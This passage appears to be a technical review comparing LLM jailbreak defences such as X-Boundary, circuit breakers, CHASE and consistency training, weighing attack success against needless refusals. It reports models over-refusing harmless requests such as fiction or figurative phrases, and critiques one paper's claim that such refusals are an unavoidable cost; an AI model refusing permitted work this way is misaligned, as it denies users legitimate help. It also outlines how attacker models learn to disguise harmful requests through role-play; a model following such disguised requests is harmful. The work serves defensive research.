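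On Qwen, as on Llama 3, refusal training and DPO do worse than X-Boundary on both measures in the table. Gradient ascent does even worse on Qwen. Its average benign refusal rate is 70.4%, and ActorAttack still succeeds 38.0% of the time. Refusing requests at random at the same rate would cut ActorAttack's success rate to about 25%.

None of these attacks uses gradients or disguises a request within a single message. Without any attack, Llama 3 with X-Boundary complied with 1.25% of HarmBench's requests. In the abstract of the published version, Lu and colleagues extend their claims to single-turn jailbreaks but give no attack success rates. Schwinn and Geisler's stronger embedding attack broke the original circuit breakers on every request. X-Boundary uses the same loss to disrupt harmful activations, so it may well fail the same way.

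### Larger and reasoning models

The contrast is greatest on Qwen2.5-14B. Circuit breakers refused 47.8% of the benign requests on average, while X-Boundary refused 7.8%. ActorAttack succeeded 23.5% of the time against circuit breakers and 25.0% against X-Boundary. X-Boundary used only 50 borderline examples here, but its training ran for 260 steps, compared with 360 for circuit breakers. In the paper's tests on Llama 3, benign refusals rose and attack success fell as training went on, so the shorter run may account for part of the gap.

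They also tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On the one based on Llama, X-Boundary cut ActorAttack's success rate from 83.5% to 34.0% and raised average benign refusals from 1.9% to 6.2%. Circuit breakers only cut the attack's success rate to 77.5%, so their low refusal rate is little evidence about the trade-off between jailbreak resistance and benign refusals. In all four refusal tests, the rates listed for X-Boundary are identical for both reasoning models, which looks like a copying error.

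Lu and colleagues suggest that X-Boundary does better on reasoning models because it is easier to train. In support, they consider activations that fall into n clusters of radius at most Δ. They claim as a theorem that a measure of the activations' spread, computed from samples of size m, stays below 48Δ whenever m ≤ n/(2Δ)². But their proof doesn't establish this, because it only shows that the measure is at most 24√(n/m), which is 48Δ or more for those values of m. The training curves are better evidence, since the loss reached the authors' chosen threshold 26% sooner on Llama 3 and 18% sooner on Qwen2.5-7B.

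### Is it the loss or the data?

X-Boundary changes both the retain data and the loss in circuit breakers. The paper builds the method up in stages to separate the effects of the two changes. Each cell again gives the average benign refusal rate, followed by ActorAttack's success rate.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data only | 17.1 / 36.5 | 12.4 / 63.0 | 24.5 / 46.0 |
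| with multi-turn data | 34.8 / 16.5 | 31.0 / 15.5 | 45.6 / 15.0 |
| with borderline benign data as well | 19.8 / 15.0 | 19.4 / 15.5 | 28.2 / 13.5 |
| with the separation loss as well (X-Boundary) | 14.8 / 16.5 | 11.9 / 17.5 | 19.8 / 16.0 |

Adding the multi-turn data to training blocked many more attacks but also roughly doubled benign refusals. A likely reason is that the added harmful answers came from conversations designed to look innocent, so they may be harder to tell from ordinary helpful answers.

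Adding borderline data accounts for 60% to 75% of the total fall in benign refusals, depending on the model, and it didn't make ActorAttack succeed more often. By these two measures, circuit breakers with borderline data match or beat plain circuit breakers on all three models, without a new loss term. But on Mistral, adding the borderline data raised the RedQueen attack's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%, and adding the separation loss as well lowered it to 13.5%.

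This average overstates the effect of the borderline data because it includes OR-Bench, the source of the training examples. On OR-Bench, the data cut Llama 3's refusals from 36.0% to 11.7%, which left little for the loss to improve. Without OR-Bench, the data accounts for 69% of the fall in refusals on Llama 3, but only 39% on Qwen and 47% on Mistral. On Qwen, adding the data raised OKTest refusals from 26.0% to 28.3%, and adding the loss then lowered them to 16.7%.

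Lu and colleagues suggest that the borderline examples help less on XSTest and OKTest because people wrote those tests, whereas language models generated the examples. The Qwen results fit this explanation, but on Llama 3 the examples reduced refusals by a larger proportion on XSTest than on PHTest, which is also machine-generated.

The separation loss seems to have an effect beyond that of the borderline data. It lowered refusals on all four test sets for all three models, while ActorAttack's success rate rose by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Measurements of the activations also support this. Training rotated the activations on borderline requests by a smaller angle when the borderline data was added, and by a still smaller angle when the separation loss was added too.

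All twelve comparisons showed an improvement, but they come from only three pairs of training runs, so they are weaker evidence than twelve independent comparisons would be. Dékány and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could move MixAT's refusal rate on XSTest by 25 points. A run that refuses less on one test set will usually refuse less on the others too, so the four results from each pair are closer to one observation than to four. If the loss had no effect, all three pairs would still favour it by chance one time in eight.

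The X-Boundary paper varied the number of borderline examples up to 500, which tests whether more data could replace the separation loss. Larger numbers reduced refusals but let more attacks through. Without the loss, the paper reports, training on 500 examples barely improved resistance to multi-turn attacks. That can't be true of every model if the staged test on Llama 3 used the 500 examples chosen for it, because ActorAttack's success rate there was only 15.0% without the loss. Still, the results suggest that the loss allows combinations of few refusals and strong attack resistance that extra data alone doesn't.

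### What the other defences were missing

Among the methods compared with X-Boundary, only circuit breakers was retrained with the borderline data (harmless requests that sound harmful). Refusal training and DPO used two UltraChat conversations for every multi-turn dialogue, and gradient ascent also used general instruction data. When X-Boundary refuses far fewer harmless requests than these three methods, the reason could be its way of disrupting activations, the separation loss, or simply the borderline data.

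Such examples may also help refusal training. Yu and colleagues included 150 XSTest prompts in theirs, and refusals on the remaining XSTest prompts rose by at most four points on any of three models. However, they didn't run a version without those prompts, and their harmful requests were single messages.

The wording of the refusals may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* divides a safe response into the refusal statement and the reasons for refusing, and finds that training on the reasons alone reduces false refusals while preserving safety. Lu and colleagues tested one recipe each for refusal training and DPO, but tuned the amount of borderline data in X-Boundary separately for every model.

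The paper therefore doesn't show whether X-Boundary has a better trade-off than refusal training or DPO would have with the same data. A test would need to add the same OR-Bench examples to both baselines, try several amounts as the paper does for X-Boundary, and compare benign refusals at an equal attack success rate. Refusal training took about 40 minutes on one GPU for Llama 3, so the comparison would need little compute.

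## Training on attacks written by other models: CHASE and consistency training

MixAT takes its paraphrases from a language model that follows a fixed list of persuasion techniques. CHASE also trains the attacking model, so it learns its own ways to disguise a request. On-policy consistency training uses disguised requests too, but it trains the defended model to answer each one as it would answer the plain request. Many of these disguises are stories or role-play, so training on them can affect how the model answers harmless requests involving fiction.

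### How CHASE trains the attacker and the defender

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, use Hermes 4 14B as the attacker and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the defender. The attacker sees no examples of jailbreaks. Its instructions only tell it to rewrite a harmful request without changing the intent, and it learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the attempts that score well more probable. For each request, the attacker writes eight versions, the defender answers them, and judge models score the answers. The reward is

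R = (1 − r) · (s + c)/2 · I,

where r is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise, s and c measure how specific and convincing the answer is, and I measures how well it fulfils the original request. Because the formula multiplies these terms, the attacker gains little by turning the request into something harmless that the defender will happily answer.

The defender is first trained with reinforcement learning on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that got past the original model. Complying gets a reward of zero, while a refusal gets at least 0.55, and more if it gives reasons and points the user to safe information. This stage includes no harmless requests. The defender learns rather slowly because training relies on differences between several answers to the same prompt, and the original model refuses nearly all of the plain requests and answers nearly all of the rewrites.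 By the end of this stage, the defender refused 48% of the rewrites.

Ordinary fine-tuning then makes the refusals more consistent. The researchers sample many answers to each rewrite and keep the best refusal, or have another model write one if the defender never refused. They fine-tune the defender on these refusals, on refusals of plain harmful requests, and on helpful answers to ordinary instructions from Alpaca, in equal parts. (They describe this as a 1:1 ratio of harmful to harmless examples, but three equal parts make it 2:1.)

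### Attacks that the defender had not seen

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender against five kinds of attack that it had not trained on, including one that translates the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They report StrongREJECT scores, which range from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer. For these tests they also report refusal rates, but not attack success rates. The share of requests that a model didn't refuse is an upper limit on attack success. The table averages the results over two sets of 100 harmful requests. Its last column is for a defender that the researchers trained on PAIR attacks instead.

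| Attack | Not refused, original (%) | Not refused, CHASE (%) | Score, original | Score, CHASE | Score, PAIR-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 90.5 | 87 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| TAP | 64.5 | 41.5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN | 70.5 | 32 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| PAP | 82.5 | 55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Translation | 27 | 27 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 67 | 48.5 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

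CHASE lowered the average score by 43%, but the share of requests that the model didn't refuse fell by only 28%. The rest of the improvement came from harmful answers that were less specific or convincing. Against PAIR, the defender refused barely more often than the original model. Its MT-Bench score also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, so some harmful answers may be weaker just because the model became worse at answering in general.

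Two further rounds of training the attacker and defender lowered the average score to 0.16 and then 0.12. The paper gives no benign refusal rates for these later models.

The PAIR-trained defender and CHASE were trained the same way except for the source of the attacks, so comparing them tests whether that source matters. The PAIR-trained model resisted PAIR much better than CHASE did, but it was barely better than the original model against the other attacks. On the four attacks that neither defender trained on, the average score fell by 9% for the PAIR-trained model and 51% for CHASE. This is good evidence that training on the attacks CHASE discovers gives broader protection than training on PAIR's. But the paper doesn't report how many harmless requests the PAIR-trained model refused, so CHASE may have done better partly because it refuses more requests overall.

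The original tests of both R2D2 and CAT included attacks, such as PAIR, unlike those used in training. Markasserithodi and colleagues wrongly say that earlier researchers evaluated these methods only on the kind of attack used to train them.

### Which harmless requests it refuses

The CHASE defender refused none of 100 held-out Alpaca instructions, but it refused 55.6% of the safe questions in XSTest. It also refused 99.0% of the unsafe counterparts. The table gives the refusal rate for each type of safe question, with 25 questions per type.

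| Type of safe question | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 4 |
| Definitions | 24 |
| Historical events | 32 |
| Homonyms | 56 |
| Nonsensical discrimination against real groups | 56 |
| Real discrimination against nonsensical groups | 60 |
| Safe targets | 72 |
| Figurative language | 76 |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 84 |
| Safe contexts, such as games and fiction | 92 |

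The paper gives no XSTest result for the original model, but others have measured 5.6% (Dékány and colleagues) and 15.6% (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*). CHASE therefore seems to have raised the result by 40 to 50 percentage points, though the graders differed.

Markasserithodi and colleagues group the last four types in the table as fictional, scenario and role-play framings, and conclude that the refusals are concentrated there. But only two of the four types involve fiction, and they account for 44 of the 139 refusals. The other two are safe targets, which covers violent-sounding actions on harmless objects, and figurative language, which covers phrases like "killing time". The defender refused fiction most often, but it also refused 47.5% of the 200 questions outside the two fiction types. Most of its refusals look more like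 the lexical overfitting that Röttger and colleagues described.

### Is the cost inseparable from the protection?

In a section titled "The Cost is the Strength", Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that these refusals come with the defence. They cite an earlier finding that 98% of jailbreaks collected in the wild involve pretending, and 90% involve playing a character. Their attacker learned to use the same framings without being shown examples, because they earned the highest rewards, and the defender then learned to refuse them. On this view, a model that answered more questions about fiction would also let more jailbreaks through.

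The paper supports the claim that attackers favour fictional framings, and CHASE plausibly learned to refuse them for that reason. But the paper doesn't show that a model has to refuse harmless fiction in order to refuse harmful fiction. Nothing in the training described encourages the defender to tell the two apart. The reinforcement stage contained only harmful requests, and the harmless examples in the fine-tuning stage were general instructions, not deliberately chosen to include stories or games. A defender that refused everything fictional would have done very well on this data. Researchers could test whether refusing harmless fiction is necessary by adding it to the training data, much as X-Boundary adds borderline requests, and checking whether more attacks succeed.

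Other work shows why that omission matters. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that training a defence only on attacks can teach it to prepend refusals to harmless requests too. This made a Llama model refuse a school arithmetic problem. *MAGIC* (2026), another method that trains an attacker and a defender together, adds a reward to keep the defender from refusing every request.

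The CHASE defender's refusals of fiction also protect it less than the argument suggests. It refused 92% of the harmless questions set in games and stories, but handwritten role-play jailbreaks from the JailbreakBench collection still succeeded against it 27.8% of the time. It is apparently not very good at recognising role-play itself.

Paulus and colleagues come closest to running the missing experiment. In their AdvGame method, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests. It earns rewards when the defender refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one, and the defender earns rewards for the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and the same Llama model that CHASE uses. They measured refusals on XSTest and on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which imitate the style of jailbreaks. For comparison, they ran Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online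 Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | PAIR success | TAP success | GCG success | XSTest refusal | WildJailbreak benign refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 15.6 | 1.2 |
| with Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| with AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 12.0 | 30.1 |
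| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 17.6 | 0 |
| with Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 17.2 | 1.6 |
| with AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 18.8 | 5.6 |

On Llama, AdvGame blocked most PAIR and TAP attacks without adding refusals on XSTest, so a defence against disguised requests doesn't have to refuse half of XSTest. But the model also refused 30.1% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 1.2%. That result gives the CHASE argument some support, since the cost fell on harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. On Qwen, however, AdvGame blocked PAIR and TAP slightly better still and refused only 5.6% of those requests. The price of resisting disguised requests evidently varies a great deal between models, which would be surprising if harmless and harmful disguises were inseparable. (The requests that AdvGame trained on also came from WildJailbreak, so that test may understate refusals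 elsewhere.)

There is also evidence that models have the information they need to tell harmful role-play requests from harmless ones. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed matched harmful and harmless requests in the same role-play and found that the models' activations still distinguished them, even when the jailbreak worked. Some cases will remain difficult, because a novelist and a criminal can ask for the same scene, but the XSTest questions about games and fictional characters are harmless whoever asks them.

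### Training a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training builds on the observation that models usually refuse plainly worded harmful requests. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version called BCT, which fine-tunes a model to answer the disguised version of a request with the refusal it gave to the plain version.

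On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT lowered attack success on one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it raised refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests from 1.9% to 26.9% and of XSTest questions from 10.5% to 22.1%. On Gemma 2 27B, attack success fell from 71.3% to 3.5%, while the two refusal rates each rose by less than three points, which is within sampling error. Irpan and colleagues didn't try to limit benign refusals in these experiments, and they expect that mixing harmless requests that look harmful into the training data would reduce them.

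Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained on fixed answers tend to memorise their wording. In their method, OPCT, the model in training reads the disguised request x′ and writes its own answer y. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request x and computes how probable each token of that answer is. Training reduces the average of

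log p(yₜ | x′, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the token at position t, p is the model in training and p₀ is the frozen copy. If the model starts to help with a harmful request, the frozen copy gives those words a low probability, because it would have refused the plain version. The difference is then large, and training pushes the model away from that answer. The corrections apply to whatever the model currently writes, so they change as the model does.

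### Attack success and capability

For the jailbreak experiments, Han and colleagues split 200 HarmBench requests evenly between training and testing. They paired each request with a role-play or scenario disguise, mostly from a public collection of PAIR attacks. The test used similar disguises, so it shows whether the protection extends to new requests but provides little evidence about other kinds of attack, such as GCG.

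In a harder test, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Each attacker trained on 15 of the test requests and then had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 others. The table gives attack success for both tests, followed by accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following precise instructions), all in per cent.

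| Model | Fixed attacks | Trained attacker | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6 | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| with BCT | 0 | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| with OPCT | 0 | 0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| with BCT | 4.1 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| with OPCT | 0 | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2 | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
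| with BCT | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| with OPCT | 1.1 | 0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

(The paper's text gives lower success rates for the trained attacker against BCT, about 12% and 4% on the two Qwen models.)

OPCT stopped almost every attack by the trained attacker, which had succeeded on at least 94% of requests against the original models. On the two Qwen models, it did clearly better than BCT. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, both defences stopped every attack, but BCT destroyed nearly all of the model's capability, while OPCT preserved most of it. Still, the phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title understates the losses with OPCT: Qwen3-8B dropped 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and IFEval fell by 8 to 16 points on all three models.

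Han and colleagues don't report benign refusal rates for the models they trained against jailbreaks. They say BCT made gpt-oss-20b refuse many more harmless requests than OPCT did, but give no figures. They measured over-refusal only in separate models trained to mention safety hazards. The jailbreak results therefore don't show how training affected the tradeoff between jailbreak resistance and benign refusals, because a model that had learned to refuse every story would have resisted these attacks just as well.

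### Refusing a style or ignoring it

CHASE rewards a model for refusing disguised requests, while consistency training aims to make the model respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain version. If this works, the model should answer a harmless request in a role-play as readily as the same request asked plainly, so in principle consistency training should cause fewer benign refusals than CHASE.

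Irpan and colleagues and Han and colleagues both trained only on harmful requests. A model should refuse these whether it ignores the disguise or treats it as a reason to refuse, so training on them can't teach it to do one rather than the other. Gemini's refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests suggest that it had partly learned to refuse the disguise itself. Adding harmless requests in the same disguises to the training data would address this. The original model would answer the plain version, so the model in training would have to answer the disguised one too. This would require more training pairs but no new loss.

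Ignoring the framing altogether would also cause mistakes. If someone asks how to kill a character in a video game, the question is harmless only because it is about a game. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. The training data would therefore need some pairs of harmless requests in which the fictional setting changes the meaning, with the model's answer to the full question as the target.

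## Why the same methods get different refusal figures

Two papers report very different XSTest refusal rates for the public Llama-3-8B model with latent adversarial training. Yu and colleagues measured 2.0% in their tests of ReFAT, while *MIXAT* reports 36.4%. If the lower figure is right, latent adversarial training made Llama 3 much harder to jailbreak without making it refuse more of these borderline requests, but if the higher one is right, the model refuses over a third of them.

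### Is it the same model?

Dékány and colleagues name the model they downloaded, LLM-LAT/robust-llama3-8b-instruct. Yu and colleagues state only that they used the latent-trained Llama-3-8B that Sheshadri and colleagues released, but the MMLU scores support the inference that this is probably the same model. The latent-trained model scored 2.1 points below the original Llama 3 in the ReFAT paper and 2.5 points below it in the MixAT paper. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a drop of 2.5 points for this model but none for their refusal-trained model, so a mix-up between those two is unlikely.

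The table compares the conditions of the two tests.

| | Yu and colleagues | *MIXAT* |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest questions | 100, held out from training | All 250 |
| Chat template | Not stated | Each model's own |
| Temperature | Not stated | 0 |
| Precision | Not stated | 4 bits per weight |
| Scoring | Average over three harm classifiers | A check for refusals, with no details |
| Original Llama 3, refusals (%) | 2.8 | 2.0 |
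| Latent-trained Llama 3, refusals (%) | 2.0 | 36.4 |

The two papers report nearly the same refusal figures for the original model. The difference in their results must therefore come from something that affects the latent-trained model much more than the original, not simply from one test being harder.

The choice of questions is an unlikely explanation. A rate of 36.4% means that the model refused 91 of the 250 questions. A random sample of 100 would contain about 36 of those refusals, with a standard deviation of

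√(100 × 0.364 × 0.636 × 150/249) ≈ 3.7.

Two refusals would be nine standard deviations below the expected number, so the sample would have to be far from random. Yu and colleagues don't describe how they drew it.

Compressing the model to 4 bits doesn't explain the gap either. Dékány and colleagues tested three Zephyr models with and without compression during evaluation, and the XSTest refusal rate changed by at most 3.2 points. Temperature also seems too weak to explain it. When they varied it on a Llama 3 model trained with MixAT, average attack success hardly changed, although the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts rose. They didn't test this with harmless requests, but there is no obvious reason why sampling would remove nearly all of a model's refusals.

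The chat template is harder to rule out as a cause. A model that learned to refuse inside the template might refuse less without it. Adding the template lowered the MMLU scores of both the original and the latent-trained Llama 3 by 3.2 points, so the latent-trained model was no more sensitive to it on that test. But MMLU is multiple-choice, so this result is poor evidence of how the template affects refusals.

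### Classifiers that look for harm

Scoring is the most suspicious difference. Yu and colleagues report the average compliance rate from three classifiers: HarmBench's, StrongREJECT's and Meta's Llama Guard 2. All three are designed to judge whether an answer is harmful, so they may miss a polite refusal to explain how to kill a Python process, which is useless but not harmful.

Yu and colleagues don't explain how they turned verdicts about harm into a compliance rate, and neither of the two obvious rules fits their figures. If they counted every answer that wasn't harmful as compliance, refusals would count too, and the strictest models should score close to 100%. But Mistral with R2D2 scored 80.0%, well below the original Mistral's 92.4%. If they counted only the answers that a classifier flagged as harmful, the scores should be lower than they are, because Llama Guard 2 should flag very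 few harmless answers. With none flagged by Llama Guard 2, the average over three classifiers couldn't exceed 66.7%, but every score in the paper is at least 80%.

The papers may have applied the classifiers differently. HarmBench's classifier checks whether an answer carries out a particular request, so it could in principle recognise compliance with a harmless one. A mixture of rules would lower the measured refusal rate, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. If two of the three classifiers missed every refusal and the third caught them all, a true rate of 36.4% would still be measured as about 12%.

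In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured how many refusals a harm classifier can miss. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-9B in three ways, then scored each version's answers to XSTest's safe questions with both the classifier Llama Guard 3 and a search for refusal phrases. One version used ordinary refusal training, another added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and the third used ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

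| Gemma-2-9B | Refusals by Llama Guard 3 (%) | Refusals by phrase search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| with refusal training | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| with refusal training and reasoning | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| with ORPO | 0.8 | 31.6 |

Llama Guard 3 missed every refusal that the phrase search found in the refusal-trained model. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it is unsuited to detecting refusals because it correctly labels them as safe. They attribute the opposite result on the base model, where Llama Guard 3 gave a figure of 3.2%, to that model's irregular wording, which a phrase search would miss. But if Llama Guard 3 labels refusals as safe, the 3.2% may well be unsafe answers rather than needless refusals.

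An error of this size could fully explain the conflicting results for the latent-trained model. The evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from another model and a later version of Llama Guard, and because Yu and colleagues averaged the results of three classifiers.

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found that safety rankings can also mix different measurements. They ranked 24 models by their average over nine established safety tests and again by their responses to newly generated harmful prompts. The two rankings were practically unrelated (Kendall's τ = −0.016, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Seven of the nine tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, and the other two measured whether their outputs contain harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670. The two kinds of test measure different things,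 so a score on one can't replace a score on the other.

The 36.4% figure is much more credible than the 2.0%, partly because other groups also found high refusal rates. On OR-Bench, Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3 with latent adversarial training refused 38.4% of borderline requests, and Yi and colleagues found 44.6%. Both counted refusals directly. Their questions differ from XSTest's, but the original Llama 3 refused no more than 10% of them, so the questions alone don't explain the high rates.

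This also casts doubt on the other benign refusal rates in the ReFAT paper, including the equal rates for ReFAT and refusal training on Mistral. If the classifiers missed refusals, the two models may not have been equally strict. In the retest by Yi and colleagues, the two methods again refused similar shares of borderline requests, which gives the equal rates some independent support, though ReFAT lost its advantage against attacks.

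Anyone with a suitable GPU could quickly settle the conflict by generating the public model's answers to all 250 safe XSTest questions, then scoring the same answers with the three harm classifiers and with a judge that detects refusals.

### What each count misses

Searching for phrases is a better way to count refusals than looking for harm. Nguyen and colleagues cite a comparison in which phrase searches came close to the judgments of three human annotators on XSTest and OKTest. But their own phrase list includes expressions such as "it's not appropriate", which could also appear in a helpful answer about etiquette.

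Circuit breakers can also make a model write gibberish, so Zou and colleagues added a perplexity check to their keyword search. The table shows how four kinds of unhelpful or partly helpful answer to a harmless request would normally count under each method.

| Answer | Harm classifier | Phrase search | Phrase search with perplexity | Judge asked about refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in stock phrases | Safe | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
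| Refusal in unusual words | Safe | Often missed | Often missed | Refusal |
| Gibberish | Safe | Missed | Refusal | Depends on its instructions |
| Refusal phrase followed by help | Safe | Refusal | Refusal | Depends on its instructions |

The best method for counting refusals depends partly on the defence. Refusal training tends to produce stock phrases, which a phrase search will find. The same search would make circuit breakers look better than they are, because it would count a broken answer as compliance. A harm classifier would overstate the helpfulness of every defence, as the table defines it, and especially that of the strictest ones.

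### Training on the test

Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on XSTest's prompts, so XSTest can't be used to test those models. Yu and colleagues, however, kept 100 of its 250 safe questions for testing.

A held-out split like this stops a model from passing merely by memorising the test answers, but the held-out questions still come from the same people and follow the same ten types as the training questions. A random split would put about 15 questions of each type in training and 10 in the test. A model could learn that XSTest's homonyms and figures of speech are harmless and still refuse other borderline requests. The split therefore doesn't test whether the training carries over beyond XSTest to the questions that users ask.

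Training on XSTest certainly didn't stop Mistral with circuit breakers from refusing most of the OR-Bench questions that Chen and colleagues asked it.

Yu and colleagues used answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the targets for the 150 training questions, so Llama 3 trained on its own answers while Mistral and Gemma trained on another model's. They also trained R2D2 and CAT on the same mixed dataset as ReFAT, which keeps differences in training data from affecting the comparison between these methods but makes their results harder to compare with other papers'. Llama 3 with CAT refused 3.4% of XSTest in the ReFAT paper and 51.6% in *MIXAT*. The XSTest examples, the harm classifiers and the separate training runs could all have contributed, and the published results don't separate their effects.

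The XSTest examples can't explain the conflicting refusal figures for the latent-trained model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained it without them, yet it had the lowest refusal rate of any model in the ReFAT paper. This is another reason to suspect the scoring.

Yu and colleagues may also have scored all 250 XSTest questions, although their paper clearly describes a test on 100. Eleven of their 15 XSTest compliance rates are exact multiples of 0.4 points, as they would be if each rate were a whole number of questions out of 250. Chance alone would produce about four. If the test did cover all 250 questions, it included the 150 used in training. The pattern isn't proof, because averaging several classifiers can produce other fractions.

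Generating new questions avoids the problem of training on the test. Deniz and colleagues have a language model write borderline harmless questions based on Wikipedia, and then check that each one is on topic, harmless and well written. They favour questions that separate models from one another. If a share p of models answers a question acceptably, its separability is

p(1 − p),

which is highest when half of the models succeed and zero when all of them do the same thing. This is a good way to rank models. It is a poor way to estimate how often any of them refuses, because the selection removes the questions that every model answers.

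Training data also affect the refusal-training baseline, which should be constant across these comparisons. Refusal-trained Llama 3 had a refusal rate of 3.6% on XSTest in the ReFAT paper and 27.2% in the X-Boundary paper. Nguyen and colleagues started from base models and mixed safety data with 16,000 ordinary harmless instructions, and their refusal-trained models had refusal rates between 36.0% and 62.4%. A badly trained baseline can make a paper's own method look good by comparison, even if nobody intended it.

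### How far judges and tests agree

Judge models agree well about refusals when instructed to look for them. Al Hasan and Biswas had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B label each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The judges' benign refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On a test of hateful statements about minorities, the judges put Llama-3.1-8B's benign refusal rate at 8.61% and 8.71%, and its harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and 1.12%.

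Some of this contrast is statistical, because most of the models rarely complied with toxic requests, and small disagreements can strongly affect a correlation when the rates barely vary. But the judges also disagreed about ambiguous answers, such as those that give a warning and then offer indirect help. Comparing attack success rates across papers therefore requires at least as much caution as comparing benign refusal rates.

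Al Hasan and Biswas also checked 50 XSTest answers on which they say the judges disagreed. A human agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and with the Qwen judge on 41. If the judges gave different labels to all 50 answers, the human could have agreed with at most one judge on each, so the two figures should total no more than 50. The high agreement between the judges is better evidence than this check, though both judges can make the same mistake.

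The choice of test affects refusal figures more than the choice between two competent judges. Airavata refused 40.70% of OR-Bench's benign requests but 1.56% of XSTest's, while Teuken, a European model, refused 4.62% and 11.11%, so which model looks more prone to needless refusals depends on the test. These are extreme cases. Across all the models in the paper's table, the rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.76, so a model that refuses a lot on one usually does so on the other.

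The XSTest rates in that audit may be too low. Each corresponds to a whole number out of 450, the total number of safe and unsafe XSTest prompts, although only the 250 safe prompts can produce benign refusals. If the denominator was 450, the true rates are 1.8 times as high, and Llama-3-8B's would be 7.6% instead of 4.22%. This wouldn't change the ranking on XSTest, but it would affect comparisons with figures from other papers.

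Even without such errors, estimates for the same unmodified model vary. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 2.0% of XSTest in *MIXAT* and 6.8% in the X-Boundary paper. A five-point difference between figures from two papers is therefore no basis for preferring one method. The uncertainty is even larger for newly trained models, because their results also depend on the random seed used in training.

### Small models from 2023 and 2024

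Most of the evidence about R2D2, CAT, latent adversarial training, circuit breakers and ReFAT comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024, including Zephyr, Mistral 7B, Llama 2, Llama 3 and the early Gemma models. Dékány and colleagues tested MixAT and CAT on the largest models in these comparisons, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. CAT's XSTest refusals were 10.4 points higher on the 32B model than on the 14B model, while MixAT's were 6.8 points lower. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show a trend.

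Not all of the 2026 papers fill this gap. Nguyen and colleagues included Qwen3-8B, which is newer, but compared ordinary post-training methods instead of adversarial ones. Al Hasan and Biswas tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, none of which had any of these defences. The two papers on consistency training used newer models, but only Irpan and colleagues reported benign refusal rates for their jailbreak defence.

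Results on old models may not carry over to newer ones. Al Hasan and Biswas's table shows OR-Bench refusals falling from 11.12% for Llama-3-8B to 3.67% for Llama-3.1-8B, although they argue that refusal behaviour is stable within a family of models. Larger models aren't necessarily safer either. On the new harmful prompts that Deniz and colleagues generated, safety in the Gemma 3 family fell from 93.8% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 85.5% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

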